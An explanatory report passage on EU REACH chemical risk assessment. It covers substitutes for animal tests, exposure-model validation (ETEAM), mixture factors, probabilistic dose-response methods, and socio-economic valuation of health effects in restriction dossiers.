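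A 90-day study is much harder to replace. A cell test might show that liver cells in a dish respond at a certain concentration of the chemical. To use this result, an assessor must estimate what daily intake would produce that concentration in a person's liver, using a model of how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down the chemical. The assessor must also decide whether the response is harmful, since cells adapt to many disturbances without damage. The factors of 4 and 2.5 in the DNEL calculation adjust for differences between rats and people, so they are unnecessary for a test on human cells, but the assessor needs a new allowance for differences between cells in a dish and a whole person.

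Because of these difficulties, Annex XI treats positive and negative results from cell tests differently. A positive result from a suitable method can count as evidence of a dangerous property. After a negative result, the company must normally still carry out the standard test, unless a formal validation study has established the method and the result is adequate for the purpose. This requirement is reasonable because a lack of response in liver cells is no evidence about the kidneys, the nerves or a developing embryo. It also limits how many animal tests can be avoided by using cell tests, since companies usually hope for a negative result.

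According to Mondaq's *The End Of Animal Testing?* (2026), laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals for regulatory testing between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety. In June 2026 the European Commission published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments*, which contains 22 actions, including ways to speed up the validation of new methods and "regulatory exploration spaces" for them. The roadmap is not binding, but the Commission has committed to implementing the short-term actions by the end of 2029. Some of these would need changes to laws such as REACH.

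The central condition for a non-animal method is that it must protect people and the environment as well as the method it replaces, but this is hard to test. If regulators require the same result as the rat study, the new method will reproduce that study's errors. If they require it to protect people equally well, they need to know how well the rat study protects them, and for most chemicals there are no human data to check this against. Regulators will probably have to decide what counts as equivalent separately for each effect.

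### A larger assessment factor

An assessor with a short or incomplete study can also keep the study and divide its result by a larger factor. If the invented substance had only a 28-day study with the same no-effect dose of 50 mg/kg a day, the duration factor would rise from 2 to 6 (see the table in the first section). The DNEL would fall from 0.25 to 0.083. Without a longer study, the RCR at an exposure of 0.1 would therefore rise from 0.4 to 1.2, reversing the conclusion.

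Using a factor of 6 instead of 2 amounts to assuming that a 90-day study would have found a no-effect dose three times lower, at about 17. Any result above 20 would have brought the RCR below 1. If the longer study would also have found 50, for example, the exposure met the standard, and the company may pay for protective measures it did not need. If it would have found 10, the correct DNEL is 0.05 and the RCR is 2, so even the larger factor was not cautious enough.

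Dividing a short study's no-effect dose by a larger factor can only correct for effects that the study could in principle have shown. A standard 28-day study does not follow animals through pregnancy, so it cannot show whether the substance causes birth defects, whatever factor is applied.

Annex XI does not list a larger factor among the substitutes. Below 100 tonnes a year, REACH normally requires only the 28-day study for repeated doses, and the factor of 6 is part of the ordinary calculation. Above 100 tonnes, the company must still submit a 90-day study or an acceptable replacement to ECHA, whatever factor it applies in the meantime. The National Law Review notes that the Commission could still propose stricter data requirements for substances in low tonnage bands.

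### No test because exposure is low

Annex XI also allows a company to leave out certain tests if hardly anyone comes into contact with the substance. The company can show that the substance is rigorously contained and handled under strictly controlled conditions throughout its life cycle. Alternatively, it can show that exposure is absent or insignificant in every use, that the existing data support an appropriate DNEL or PNEC, and that exposure is always well below that level.

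The second option is meant to avoid a hazard test, but it depends on knowing the hazard well enough to say what "well below" means. The law generally bars a company from using a DNEL from a 28-day study to justify omitting the 90-day study. So the maker of the invented substance could not use its DNEL of 0.083 to claim the exemption, even if it reduced exposure to 0.01.

This substitute allows a test result to be omitted, so the hazard stays unknown. If a customer later finds a new use for the substance, or if the controls fail, the regulator has no hazard data to consult. The argument is also only as reliable as the exposure estimate, which in most registrations comes from a model.

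### How assessors estimate exposure

Assessors can measure exposure at work by attaching a small air sampler near a worker's nose and mouth for a shift. But exposure varies from day to day and between sites, typically with many low readings and a few very high ones. If the middle reading is 1 milligram per cubic metre and the readings follow a common skewed distribution (lognormal, with a geometric standard deviation of 3), one shift in ten exceeds about 4 milligrams per cubic metre. An assessor who takes three random measurements has a 73% chance of sampling none of these high-exposure shifts. Measurements from a few factories also describe only those factories, which was one of the problems with the applications for chromium trioxide.

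REACH covers too many substances and uses for companies to measure exposure for each one, so ECHA's guidance recommends working in tiers. A first-tier model uses a few facts about the task to produce an exposure estimate that should be too high rather than too low. If the risk characterisation ratio (RCR) is below 1 even with this estimate, the assessor can stop. Otherwise, the company improves the protective measures or moves on to a more detailed model or to measurements.

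The most widely used first-tier tool is the ECETOC TRA, from the European Centre for Ecotoxicology and Toxicology of Chemicals, an industry-funded research body. The user picks a process category, such as brushing on a coating, and states how volatile or dusty the substance is. These inputs determine a starting value, which the tool multiplies by factors for task duration, ventilation, the substance's concentration in the product and protective equipment.

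In a hypothetical case, one assessor starts with an exposure estimate of 100 mg/m³. Extraction at the workbench removes 90%, which leaves 10 mg/m³, and a factor of 0.2 for a task that lasts under an hour reduces this to 2 mg/m³. A second assessor puts the same task in another process category, with a starting value of 500 mg/m³, and does not count the extraction. Applying the same factor for duration gives 100 mg/m³. Both assessors' arithmetic is correct, but the second estimate is fifty times the first.

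### What the ETEAM project found

ETEAM, the most comprehensive evaluation of these tools so far, examined, among other things, whether real assessors disagree this much. The German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) funded it. *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments* (Schlueter and Tischer, 2020) reviews the project and later studies, and describes an evaluation of four tools: the ECETOC TRA, MEASE, the EMKG-EXPO-TOOL and Stoffenmanager. The researchers compared the tools' underlying concepts and sources of uncertainty, gave the same situations to different users, and compared the tools' estimates with independent workplace measurements. Schlueter and Tischer are not neutral observers, because they work for BAuA, which also develops the EMKG-EXPO-TOOL.

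The most troubling result came from the exercise in which different users entered identical short descriptions of workplaces into the tools. Their estimates for the same situation and tool generally differed by several orders of magnitude. The choice of process category and of dustiness contributed most to the spread, and mistakes about local extraction added a good deal. Users said the tools were easy to learn, but the tools they found simplest did not produce more reliable estimates. The spread was not mainly due to some users always being cautious and others always being optimistic, a pattern that a regulator could have corrected for.

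Variation was larger, not smaller, for situations that the researchers had described well. Schlueter and Tischer do not establish why, but a longer description may give users more to interpret. They recommend training, clearer definitions and examples from particular industries.

Differences between assessors' exposure estimates affect the risk characterisation ratio (RCR) more than most gaps in the hazard data. Replacing the 90-day study with a 28-day one changed the RCR of the invented substance by a factor of 3. If two assessors' exposure estimates differ by a factor of 100, one could report an RCR of 0.04 and the other 4 for the same workplace. Schlueter and Tischer conclude that this variation is likely to outweigh any safety margin built into the exposure tools.

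The tools did better when compared with measurements. They overestimated exposure in most cases, as they should, but their estimates for some activities were not cautious enough. Under ECHA's guidance, an assessor should use a value near the top of the range of exposures (the 75th or 90th percentile), and the tools' estimates did not always reach that level. ETEAM had no measurements for some process categories, and the data on skin exposure were too poor for meaningful validation.

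ECETOC set up a working group to examine the findings and objected to several of them. Many datasets contained only a few samples, and a small number of datasets strongly influenced the overall result. Nobody had tested statistically whether the data were representative. ECETOC also argued that the researchers had sometimes assigned the wrong process category, and so blamed the tool for an error in its use. It said it was premature to conclude that its tool underestimates exposure for some activities.

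The objection about wrong categories is serious for the tool's accuracy, but it should not reassure regulators much. If specialists validating a tool can choose the wrong category from old records, companies filling in thousands of registrations will do so too. Studies with other data have also found underestimates. In a Japanese study of ethylbenzene, the ECETOC TRA gave too low a value for 3 of 52 manufacturing tasks and 27 of 85 painting tasks, all of them ship hull painting. When researchers in the Netherlands measured methyl methacrylate during floor coating, 12 of 14 samples exceeded the estimate. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden compared three models with workplace measurements and found that 31% of the measured exposures exceeded the ECETOC TRA's estimate, compared with 17% for Stoffenmanager and 3% for ART, a more detailed model.

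In a controlled experiment on spray painting with toluene, the ECETOC TRA overestimated exposure by a factor of 3.6, which is about right for a first screening. But a Korean study of solvents found, as earlier studies had, that the models tend to overestimate low exposures and underestimate high ones. This is a problem for regulators because overestimates lead to unnecessary controls at clean workplaces, while underestimates can allow the workplaces with the highest exposure to pass.

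At a conference on ETEAM in 2014, ECHA and BAuA agreed that almost all exposure estimates in REACH registrations came from generic models, chiefly the ECETOC TRA. Developers have since revised several of the tools, and MEASE, for example, now includes a guide to choosing the process category. Schlueter and Tischer say that new validation studies are needed to show whether such changes have worked. Until then, an RCR of 0.01 from a first-tier model is reasonable evidence of control if someone has checked the inputs, but an RCR of 0.8 is weak evidence.

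### Allowing for mixtures

An assessment of a single substance, even with perfect test data and a perfect exposure estimate, leaves out the other substances people are exposed to at the same time. If someone is exposed to five chemicals that damage the same organ in the same way, each with an RCR of 0.4, each chemical passes because its ratio is below 1, but the ratios add up to 2.

The simple form of the mixture assessment factor would apply the same number to every substance to leave room for exposure to other chemicals. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reports that a group of chemists argued for a more selective version, a "mixture allocation factor", in a policy paper in *Science*. Their concern is coincidental mixtures, which arise when a new chemical enters an environment that already contains others. They describe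 the acceptable total risk as a "risk cup", an idea the US Environmental Protection Agency developed for pesticides. Each chemical fills part of the cup, and regulators should keep it from overflowing.

The table compares the two versions using an invented mixture of five substances. A flat factor of 5 limits each substance's ordinary RCR to 0.2. The selective version shown here sets the ceiling only as low as needed to bring the total down to 1.

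| Substance | RCR now | Flat factor of 5 | Selective ceiling of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.35 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The flat factor requires users of A to cut exposure by more than three quarters and users of B by a third, which brings the total well below what was necessary. Under the selective version, only exposure to A changes.

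The case for some factor is strong in principle, because the factor of 1 that REACH applies now in effect assumes that no other substance contributes to the risk. A flat factor is also practical when data are missing. Nobody knows every mixture that people and rivers will be exposed to, and a flat factor lets a company assess its own substance without knowing about anyone else's.

One argument against a flat mixture factor is that it affects substances whether or not they contribute to a risky mixture. Adding up the ratios makes sense if the substances act on the body in similar ways, but the effects of a chemical that irritates the lungs and one that damages the liver do not simply add up. A mixture factor also multiplies the several cautious factors already included in the DNEL. In the invented case of the 28-day study, a mixture factor of 5 would raise the overall factor from 600 to 3,000.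 The exposure estimate may also be too high already. A company would then have to reduce exposure or pay for better data because of several allowances for uncertainty, which are unlikely to all be needed at once.

The selective version addresses the complaint about harmless contributors, but it requires far more information. To set the ceiling of 0.55, a regulator must know which substances occur together and how large each RCR is. This may be feasible where monitoring data exist, as they do for rivers, for instance. But for most of the substances in the German sample, even the data on the single substance were incomplete or came from a substitute.

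EU law requires neither version. When the presidency of the Council of the European Union listed changes the Commission could make through the annexes of REACH, it mentioned digital safety data sheets and new data requirements for recently introduced hazard classes, but no mixture factor.

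## Turning toxicity data into expected cases of disease

Even with a sound test and a reliable exposure estimate, the usual calculation yields a ratio rather than the number of cases that SEAC needs. Weihsueh Chiu worked on this problem for the OECD as part of an EU-financed project on the economic analysis of chemicals, and presented his work in Helsinki in July 2016. In a 2017 paper, he examined whether economists can reuse assessments that toxicologists wrote for another purpose.

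### What an economic analysis needs

Cautious values suit a safety assessment but bias an economic analysis. If an assessor assumes a worst-case exposure ten times the typical one, the analysis will greatly overestimate how much illness a ban would prevent.

In his slides, Chiu compared what an economist needs with what assessors usually supply, and judged whether analysts could fill each gap without redoing the whole assessment.

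| What an economist needs | What a typical assessment contains | Can analysts fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical exposure, now and under each option | Often a typical and a worst-case estimate, with enough detail to recalculate them | Yes |
| A conclusion on whether the substance causes the effect | Not always a clear one | Yes |
| Effects that matter economically, each counted once | Many effects with no direct economic meaning, and little on how they overlap | Sometimes |
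| The number or severity of cases at each dose | Usually a no-effect dose and fixed factors, except for cancer | Yes, with a probabilistic method |

Effects overlap when one leads to another. If a chemical lowers a hormone in pregnant women and their children have lower IQs as a result, an analyst who assigns a value to both effects counts the same harm twice.

Chiu's case studies covered the solvent dichloromethane, PFOA (one of the PFAS), and the flame retardant HBCD, which was assessed separately for people and for the environment. In the human assessment of HBCD, the exposure data were easier to use than the effects data, because the assessors had estimated both typical and worst-case exposures. They based their no-effect dose on increased liver weight, which they thought probably resulted from the liver making more enzymes. They also reported effects on the thyroid and pituitary glands,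 which might matter more to a patient, but it was less clear that HBCD caused them.

An economist can't use a ratio of 3 between the predicted environmental concentration and the PNEC to work out how many fish would die, or what people who fish or swim in the river would lose. Leonardo Trasande of New York University, who reviewed the paper for the workshop, observed in *Review of Chiu, "Chemical Risk Assessment and Translation to Socioeconomic Assessments"* that most of the methods concentrated on a single starting dose and neglected the rest of the relationship between exposure and response. He also noted that they relied heavily on animal data and on assumptions about how to apply those data to people. To value a restriction on dichloromethane, PFOA or HBCD, an economist needs the whole relationship between exposure and response.

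### Replacing fixed factors with distributions

*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) had already set out a way to estimate the missing relationship. Their method, developed in parallel with guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), keeps the animal study and the familiar corrections, but the assessor must first say exactly what the dose should protect against.

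That takes two numbers. M is the size of the effect in one person, such as a 10% change in body weight. I is the share of the population in which an effect of that size or larger may occur. The result, written HD_M^I, is the human dose at which a share I of the population has an effect of at least M. A DNEL specifies neither number. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The assessor chooses M and I together with the regulator, because both depend on how much harm is acceptable.
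2. The assessor fits several curves to the animal data and reads off the dose at which the effect reaches M, which toxicologists call the benchmark dose. Because the study used a limited number of animals, this gives a range of plausible doses.
3. The assessor converts the animal dose into a dose for the median person, who is more sensitive than half the population. This takes a correction for body size, an allowance for other differences between the species and, if the study was too short or used a different route of exposure, a further allowance. Each is a distribution, meaning a range of possible values with a probability attached to each.
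4. A further division leads from the median person to a sensitive one. If I is 1%, this is someone more sensitive than 99% of people. The size of this factor depends on how much people differ, which is itself uncertain.
5. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the dose and starts again. Chiu and Slob repeated this ten million times. The middle 90% of the results form the confidence interval.

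In one line, the calculation looks much like that of a DNEL:

HD_M^I = animal dose / (body size × other species differences × study limitations × human variability)

The distributions come from past data on many chemicals. The allowance for other species differences has a median of 1, and 90% of its values lie between about a third and three. So after correction for body size, a rat is equally likely to be more or less sensitive than a person. ECHA's default of 2.5 always assumes that the person is more sensitive. For human variability, with I at 1%, 90% of the values lie between about 2 and 42. The usual factor of 10 is one plausible value in that range.

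Step 4 combines differences in people's sensitivity with uncertainty about how large those differences are, which the method otherwise keeps separate. Better data could reduce the uncertainty but would not change the differences themselves.

### Why the intervals are so wide

Chiu and Slob tried the method on body weight changes in rats and stomach tumours in mice, analysing the tumour data in three ways. In all four analyses, the upper end of the final interval was 40 to 60 times the lower end. The table shows how the interval widened for body weight, with M set at 5% and I at 1%.

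| Dose that causes the effect | Lower end (mg/kg a day) | Upper end (mg/kg a day) | Upper / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| In rats | 5.6 | 11 | 2 |
| In the median person | 0.53 | 5.5 | 10 |
| In the most sensitive 1% of people | 0.031 | 1.4 | 45 |

The rat study contributes only a factor of 2 to the uncertainty, so a larger study with more rats would hardly narrow the result. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether people react to this substance as rats do and how much people differ from one another. A regulator considering a request for more data can use this breakdown to see which data would help.

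A DNEL from the same study is just as uncertain, although assessors state it as a single number, so the width should not count against the method. The traditional calculation is also not always cautious. Dividing the lower benchmark dose of 5.6 by the usual 100 gives 0.056, almost twice the 0.031 at which Chiu and Slob could be 95% confident of protecting 99% of people.

### From a dose to a number of cases

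The method can also run in the other direction, from an exposure to the share of people affected. Chiu and Slob assume that sensitivity follows a lognormal distribution, which gives

share affected = Φ((ln exposure − ln median dose) / σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the median dose is the dose that causes the effect in the median person, and σ measures how much people differ in sensitivity. For the rat data, the median dose is about 1.7 mg/kg a day, the midpoint of its interval on a logarithmic scale. Chiu and Slob's central value for σ is about 0.75, with 90% of plausible values between about 0.35 and 1.6.

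Suppose a million people take in 0.5 mg/kg a day of this substance, and a proposed restriction would halve their intake. The table gives the number of people with a weight change of at least 5%.

| How much people differ (σ) | Affected at 0.5 | Affected at 0.25 | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (0.35) | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Central value (0.75) | 51,000 | 5,000 | 46,000 |
| A lot (1.6) | 222,000 | 115,000 | 107,000 |

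An RCR would fall by half in all three rows, but the restriction prevents over 400 times as many cases in the last row as in the first. Uncertainty about the median dose widens this range further. The regulator can still decide without knowing σ if the restriction is cheap enough to be worthwhile for preventing 240 cases, or too expensive even for preventing 107,000.

The framework also covers cancer, and can be used to check the straight line that regulators draw from animal tumours down to zero dose. For the mouse tumours, the line gives 0.022 mg/kg a day as the dose at which 1% of people develop cancer. Chiu and Slob's lower limit is 0.011 if each person has a threshold dose above which the tumour develops, and 0.0062 if tumours arise by chance, with a probability that rises with the dose. The line is therefore less cautious than either limit at this level of risk. At a risk of one case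 in 10,000 people, the line gives 0.00022, well below the lower limit of 0.0013 for personal thresholds and close to the limit of 0.00018 for chance.

### The risk at existing reference doses

In *Beyond the RfD*, Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) examined what would happen if agencies replaced their reference doses, the American counterpart of the DNEL, with probabilistic ones. They automated the WHO method and calculated more than 1,500 probabilistic reference doses for more than 600 chemicals. When an original study had found harm even at the lowest dose tested, they kept the extra factor of 1, 3 or 10 from the original assessment but used it as the median of a distribution.

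The calculation also gives the risk that remains when exposure equals an existing reference dose. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) reports a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for most reference doses, though it was below 1 in 10,000 for some chemicals and as high as 62% at the other extreme. These are upper estimates, at 95% confidence, so the actual risk is probably lower.

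Two chemicals that just meet their official limits can therefore differ several thousandfold in estimated risk. The limits could still be right, because the effects they are based on vary widely in severity. Many people would rather accept a high chance of a slightly heavier liver than a small chance of a birth defect. But regulators would be wrong to treat every exposure at the limit as equally safe.

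Aurisano, Jolliet and colleagues later produced values for 10,145 chemicals in *Probabilistic Points of Departure and Reference Doses*. The calculation has become easy, but its result is still only as reliable as the toxicity data it uses.

### Perchloroethylene and the memory of dry cleaners

Nielsen and colleagues applied the method to perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, using data from people instead of animals. An earlier team had tested the visual memory of 65 dry-cleaning workers in the Detroit area. Workers exposed to 23.2 parts per million (ppm) scored 6% lower on average than those exposed to 11.2 ppm, and workers exposed to 40.8 ppm scored 14% lower.

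The EPA's reference concentration for the general population, 0.0059 ppm, is based partly on this study. To estimate the risk at that level, Nielsen and colleagues started with the 12 ppm difference in exposure between the two less exposed groups. Workers inhale the solvent five days a week and breathe half their daily air at work, so 12 ppm at work corresponds to continuous exposure of 12 × 5/7 × 1/2, or about 4.3 ppm.

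From there they calculated in two ways. One used WHO's general conversion factors, which come largely from animal studies, to estimate the dose that lowers scores by 5%. With a median factor of 9.7 for human variability, the dose that affects 1% of people is

4.3 / (10 × 1/3 × 9.7) = 0.13 ppm

The factor of 10 converts the lowest dose with an effect into a dose without one, and the factor of 1/3 converts that into the dose for a 5% effect. Dividing by 11 for the combined uncertainty gives 0.01 ppm at 95% confidence. The other calculation used the workers' scores directly. If a 6% drop corresponds to 4.3 ppm, a 5% drop corresponds to 3.6 ppm, which leaves only human variability and the uncertainty in the scores to account for.

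| Method | Dose for a risk of 1 in 100 (ppm) | Dose for a risk of 1 in 1,000 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| General conversion factors | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Workers' scores directly | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The risk at the EPA's limit is a little above 1 in 1,000 using the general factors and below 1 in 1,000 using the direct method. Nielsen and colleagues give the range as 0.3 to 1.5 per 1,000, compared with a cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000 at the same exposure. If a million people breathed air at the limit, as many as 300 to 1,500 would score at least 5% lower on the memory test, and about ten would develop cancer. An economic analysis that counted only the cancers would leave out the more common effect on memory.

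These numbers are based on 65 workers, all of whom had some exposure, so even the least exposed may already have lost some memory function. The workers were also healthy enough to hold a job. The calculation leaves out the effects of exposure in the womb and in early childhood, although Nielsen and colleagues point to evidence that these effects last. Because a 5% lower score is not a disease, somebody still has to decide what avoiding it is worth.

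### Triclosan: two methods, two answers

Perchloroethylene is unusual because there are data on people exposed to it. REACH dossiers consist almost entirely of animal data, while most published estimates of the health costs of chemicals use epidemiology, the study of disease in human populations. *Comparison of methods for calculating the health costs of endocrine disrupters* (Prichystalova, Fini and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches for triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of soaps and toothpastes that may interfere with hormones.

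For the toxicological estimate, they took the dose that changed an organ or hormone by 5% in rats, divided it by 10 to account for differences between rats and people, and used a distribution to account for differences among people. They converted the result into a concentration in urine and compared it with European measurements. For effects on the testes, the critical concentration was 2.28 milligrams per litre, and average exposure in children was 0.01 milligrams per litre. They calculated that 4,894 of Europe's 16.3 million boys aged five to ten, or 0.03%, had an exposure above their personal critical level.

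The epidemiological method estimates what share of cases would not have occurred without the exposure. In an American study, the girls with the highest triclosan levels entered puberty early 1.17 times as often as the others. If triclosan is the cause, it accounts for (1.17 − 1) / 1.17, or 14.5%, of the early puberty cases among the most exposed girls. Prichystalova and colleagues applied this share to the most exposed quarter of 7.8 million European girls.

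| Effect | Cases estimated from rats | Cases estimated from people |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter vas deferens (the duct that carries sperm), boys aged 5–10 | 4,894 | No suitable study |
| Change in the thyroid hormone T3, adolescents | 0 | 88,957 to 303,759 |
| Early puberty, girls aged 6–8 | 0 | 281,923 |
| Obesity, adults | Not calculated | 7,199,228 |

Only obesity had a cost per case, €811 a year in direct health care, which gives a total of €5.8 billion a year. The rat studies yielded no cost estimate because nobody has estimated the cost of a reduction in vas deferens weight.

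Prichystalova and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the many assumptions behind the toxicological models and to uncertainty in the human studies. Their own figures also show that the two methods do not measure the same effect for T3, since the hormone fell in the rats and rose in the American adolescents. For both T3 and puberty, the critical concentration from the rat study was about 30,000 times average human exposure. A 60-fold interval is far too narrow to account for that difference. Either people are vastly more sensitive to triclosan than rats, or the associations in the human studies have some other cause.

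The epidemiological figures are also fragile. The estimate of 281,923 girls combines exposure data from a Danish and a Swedish study. It drops to 112,769 with the Danish data alone and to zero with the Swedish data alone. The obesity estimate depends on one analysis of an American health survey, in which people with more triclosan in their urine were heavier. In another analysis of data from the same survey, they were lighter. Prichystalova and colleagues excluded the second analysis because it had no unexposed group. That reason is defensible, but a total of €5.8 billion should not depend on such a choice. They also had to assume that Americans and Europeans have similar exposure, and that the association is causal.

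Neither set of figures is good enough to justify a restriction or to rule one out. The toxicological figures also came from a simplified version of the method, which used one rat study for each effect, a fixed factor of 10 between rats and people, and no confidence interval around the zeros. Prichystalova and colleagues say that regulators should not use it without an uncertainty analysis.

### Objections to the method

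The most basic objection, raised by the triclosan case, is that the method still depends on rats and mice. Chiu and Slob assume that an effect in animals can also occur in people, and their interval does not account for the possibility that it can't. Assessors also tend to start from the most sensitive study, which biases the estimated dose downwards. Chiu addresses the first problem by giving the causal link its own probability. If toxicologists think there is a 40% chance that the weight change in the earlier example occurs in people, the expected number of prevented cases falls from 46,000 to about 18,000. This probability is a judgement, but deriving a DNEL from the same animal data in effect sets it at 100%.

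Prichystalova and colleagues worry that regulators will treat the software as a black box. Its results depend on which curve fits best and on the choice of a 5% effect, where others might choose 1% or 10%. Chiu and Slob would reply that the chosen effect size, M, at least appears in the result, so anyone can see and dispute it.

The distributions are also open to challenge. The one for human variability comes from 37 datasets on how the body processes a substance and 26 on how the body reacts to it. Nielsen and colleagues point out that most of these are small drug trials in healthy adults. Children, the elderly and the ill probably vary more, in which case the method underestimates the number of people affected. Chiu and Slob answer that the fixed factor of 10 has the same weakness, and that its level of confidence is unknown. They add that an assessor with reason to expect larger differences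 can use a wider distribution. Their answer is convincing for a risk of 1 in 100, but less so for 1 in 1,000. At that level, the median factor for human variability rises from 9.7 to 20, and the increase depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because small trials include too few people to show how the most sensitive one in a thousand reacts.

The hardest objection to answer is that some effects, such as a slightly heavier liver, have no counterpart among human diseases. Chiu would limit economic analysis to effects with a clear human equivalent for now, and he suggests that economists value milder changes later. This is sensible, but it means that the estimated benefit of regulating many substances would be zero.

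Nielsen and colleagues describe a way round this for substances that affect a measurable risk factor. Cadmium, for example, reduces the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Doctors know how that rate varies in the population and the level below which they diagnose kidney disease, so an analyst can shift the distribution by the effect of cadmium and count how many more people fall below that level. For mercury, researchers combined three studies of mothers and children and found a loss of 0.18 IQ points for each part per million in the mother's hair. If a measure lowered the mercury in hair by one part per million in the mothers of 100,000 children, the children would gain 18,000 IQ points in total. Both calculations need good data on people, which most REACH substances lack.

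### How far agencies have adopted the method

Baird, Cohen and colleagues proposed a probabilistic alternative to the reference dose in *Noncancer Risk Assessment* (1996), and the National Academies recommended a similar change in 2009. WHO has published guidance and a free spreadsheet that needs no more data than a traditional reference dose. But in 2023, Nielsen and colleagues found that most risk assessors still used the traditional approach.

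The EPA has experimented with the method, and several of its staff tried it on the irritant acrolein. But the agency has not yet made it part of its formal procedures, according to *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, a study of the PFAS known as GenX. The study calculated a reference dose of 0.001 mg/kg a day with the traditional method and 0.0005 with the probabilistic one, half as much. Under REACH, the test for adequate control still compares exposure with a DNEL.

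Lack of training is part of the explanation, and Nielsen and colleagues recommend more training. The choice of I is probably a greater obstacle, because a regulator who adopts the method has to state publicly that, for example, one person in a hundred may lose 5% of their visual memory. With a DNEL, no one has to make such a statement. An applicant on the socio-economic route already has to show that the benefits of a use outweigh its risk. SEAC could benefit from the method without any change to that test, since nothing in Article 60 prevents the applicant from estimating the risk as a number of cases.

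## Weighing expected harm against the cost of regulation

Whether a ban that would prevent 1,000 illnesses is worthwhile depends partly on whether it costs €1 million or €1 billion, and on whether the illnesses would appear soon after exposure or thirty years later. A socio-economic analysis (SEA) estimates these costs and health effects and compares what society would gain and lose with and without the measure. Applicants on the socio-economic route need an SEA, and authorities usually add one to a restriction dossier.

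Much of what is known about SEAs in practice comes from Gabbert and Hilber's *Socio-economic analysis in REACH restriction dossiers for chemicals management* (2019). They reviewed the final versions of 24 restriction dossiers on which RAC and SEAC had given opinions by December 2018, 23 of which contained an SEA. For each dossier, they recorded which effects the authority had assessed, the method it used and the result.

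### Describing what happens with and without the measure

An SEA starts by describing two futures. The first, the baseline, is what would happen without the measure, which may differ from the present if, for example, sales of the substance are already falling. The second is how companies would respond to the measure. A chrome plater that is refused an authorisation might switch to another coating, move production outside the EU or close, and the estimated cost of the refusal depends heavily on which of these the analyst assumes.

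In an authorisation, the baseline is continued use. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, reports in *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021) that several member states had wanted the baseline to be non-use, but the Commission strictly opposed this. In principle the choice makes no difference, because the difference between the two scenarios is the same size whichever is the baseline. ClientEarth argues that in practice a continued-use baseline directs attention to what current users would lose and away from what makers of safer products would gain.

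A restriction can take several forms, and the result may depend on which ones the authority compares. The dossier on diisocyanates, ingredients of polyurethane foams and glues that cause asthma in workers, examined three options. Gabbert and Hilber give these average estimates, in millions of euros a year:

| Option | Cost | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 324 | 229 |
| 2 | 148 | 324 | 176 |
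| 3 | 18,126 | 627 | −17,499 |

The third option has almost twice the benefit of the first, but the extra €303 million of benefit costs an extra €18 billion. An authority that had compared only the third option with doing nothing would have concluded that restricting diisocyanates was a bad idea. In several of the dossiers, the authority analysed only the option it already preferred.

### Counting costs and avoided harm

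The costs of a restriction include switching to a substitute, testing products, retraining staff and enforcing the rule. They also include losses to customers if the substitute works less well or costs more.

A company's loss can be much larger than society's. If a plater loses €2 million in profit but competitors with a safer process gain €1.5 million from its former customers, the net loss of profit is €0.5 million. Similarly, a dismissed worker's lost wages count towards society's loss only while the worker cannot find another job and would otherwise still be employed.

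The cost of a measure is weighed against the harm it avoids, ideally expressed as a number of cases. Few of the restriction dossiers gave such a number. Of the 23 SEAs that Gabbert and Hilber reviewed, 21 put a monetary value on economic effects, mostly the direct costs of compliance, but only ten did so for health effects. Just two quantified environmental effects. One counted water birds saved from lead shot, and the other counted the countries in which the risk characterisation ratio for fresh water would fall below 1. Sixteen left out at least one type of effect altogether.

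### Valuing illness and death

To compare illness with the cost of regulation, an analyst has to express the illness in money. The simplest way is to add up the costs of medical treatment and lost work. These figures are fairly easy to find, but they leave out pain, fear and the other reasons people want to avoid illness.

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk. SCI's *Paying the price for healthy living* explains how the OECD turns the answers into a value per case, by dividing the average payment by the average reduction in risk. If people would pay €50 on average to reduce their risk of an illness by 1 in 10,000, the value is

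€50 / (1 / 10,000) = €500,000 per case

The €500,000 is what 10,000 people would together pay to have one fewer case of the illness among them, and it doesn't imply that anyone would accept the illness in return for that sum.

The OECD carried out its first round of such surveys in 2022. Each of the 46 surveys covered one health effect, and the OECD surveyed every effect in at least five countries. OECD's *Surveys of willingness to pay to avoid negative chemicals-related health effects* lists kidney disease, asthma, infertility and very low birth weight among the effects. Newer papers from the project add to this list. *Valuing a reduction in the risk of non-fatal cancer* covers ten countries, and *Valuing a reduction in the risk of miscarriage* (Dockins, Dussaux and colleagues, 2026) covers nine. Hu, Nurmi and colleagues value avoiding an underactive thyroid, which can result from exposure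 to phthalates and bisphenols. Another survey covers skin allergies, which the European Commission notes can become long-term and affect people's work and wellbeing.

These studies fill part of the gap that Prichystalova and colleagues faced with triclosan, when they could estimate the cost of obesity but not of the changes they had calculated from rat studies. The match is still imperfect because a small fall in a thyroid hormone may never lead to a diagnosis of an underactive thyroid.

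*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* distinguishes three measures that analysts use to value deaths: the value of a statistical life, the value of a year of life, and the value of a quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full one. The choice of measure greatly affects the result. The restriction dossier on methanol valued each avoided death at €1 million. The dossier on p-dichlorobenzene, used in toilet blocks, valued a year of life at €50,000 or €120,000, so a death ten years early would count for €0.5 million or €1.2 million. The dossier on cadmium in artists' paints counted a cancer case as a loss of 1.65 quality-adjusted life years at €51,000 each, or about €84,000.

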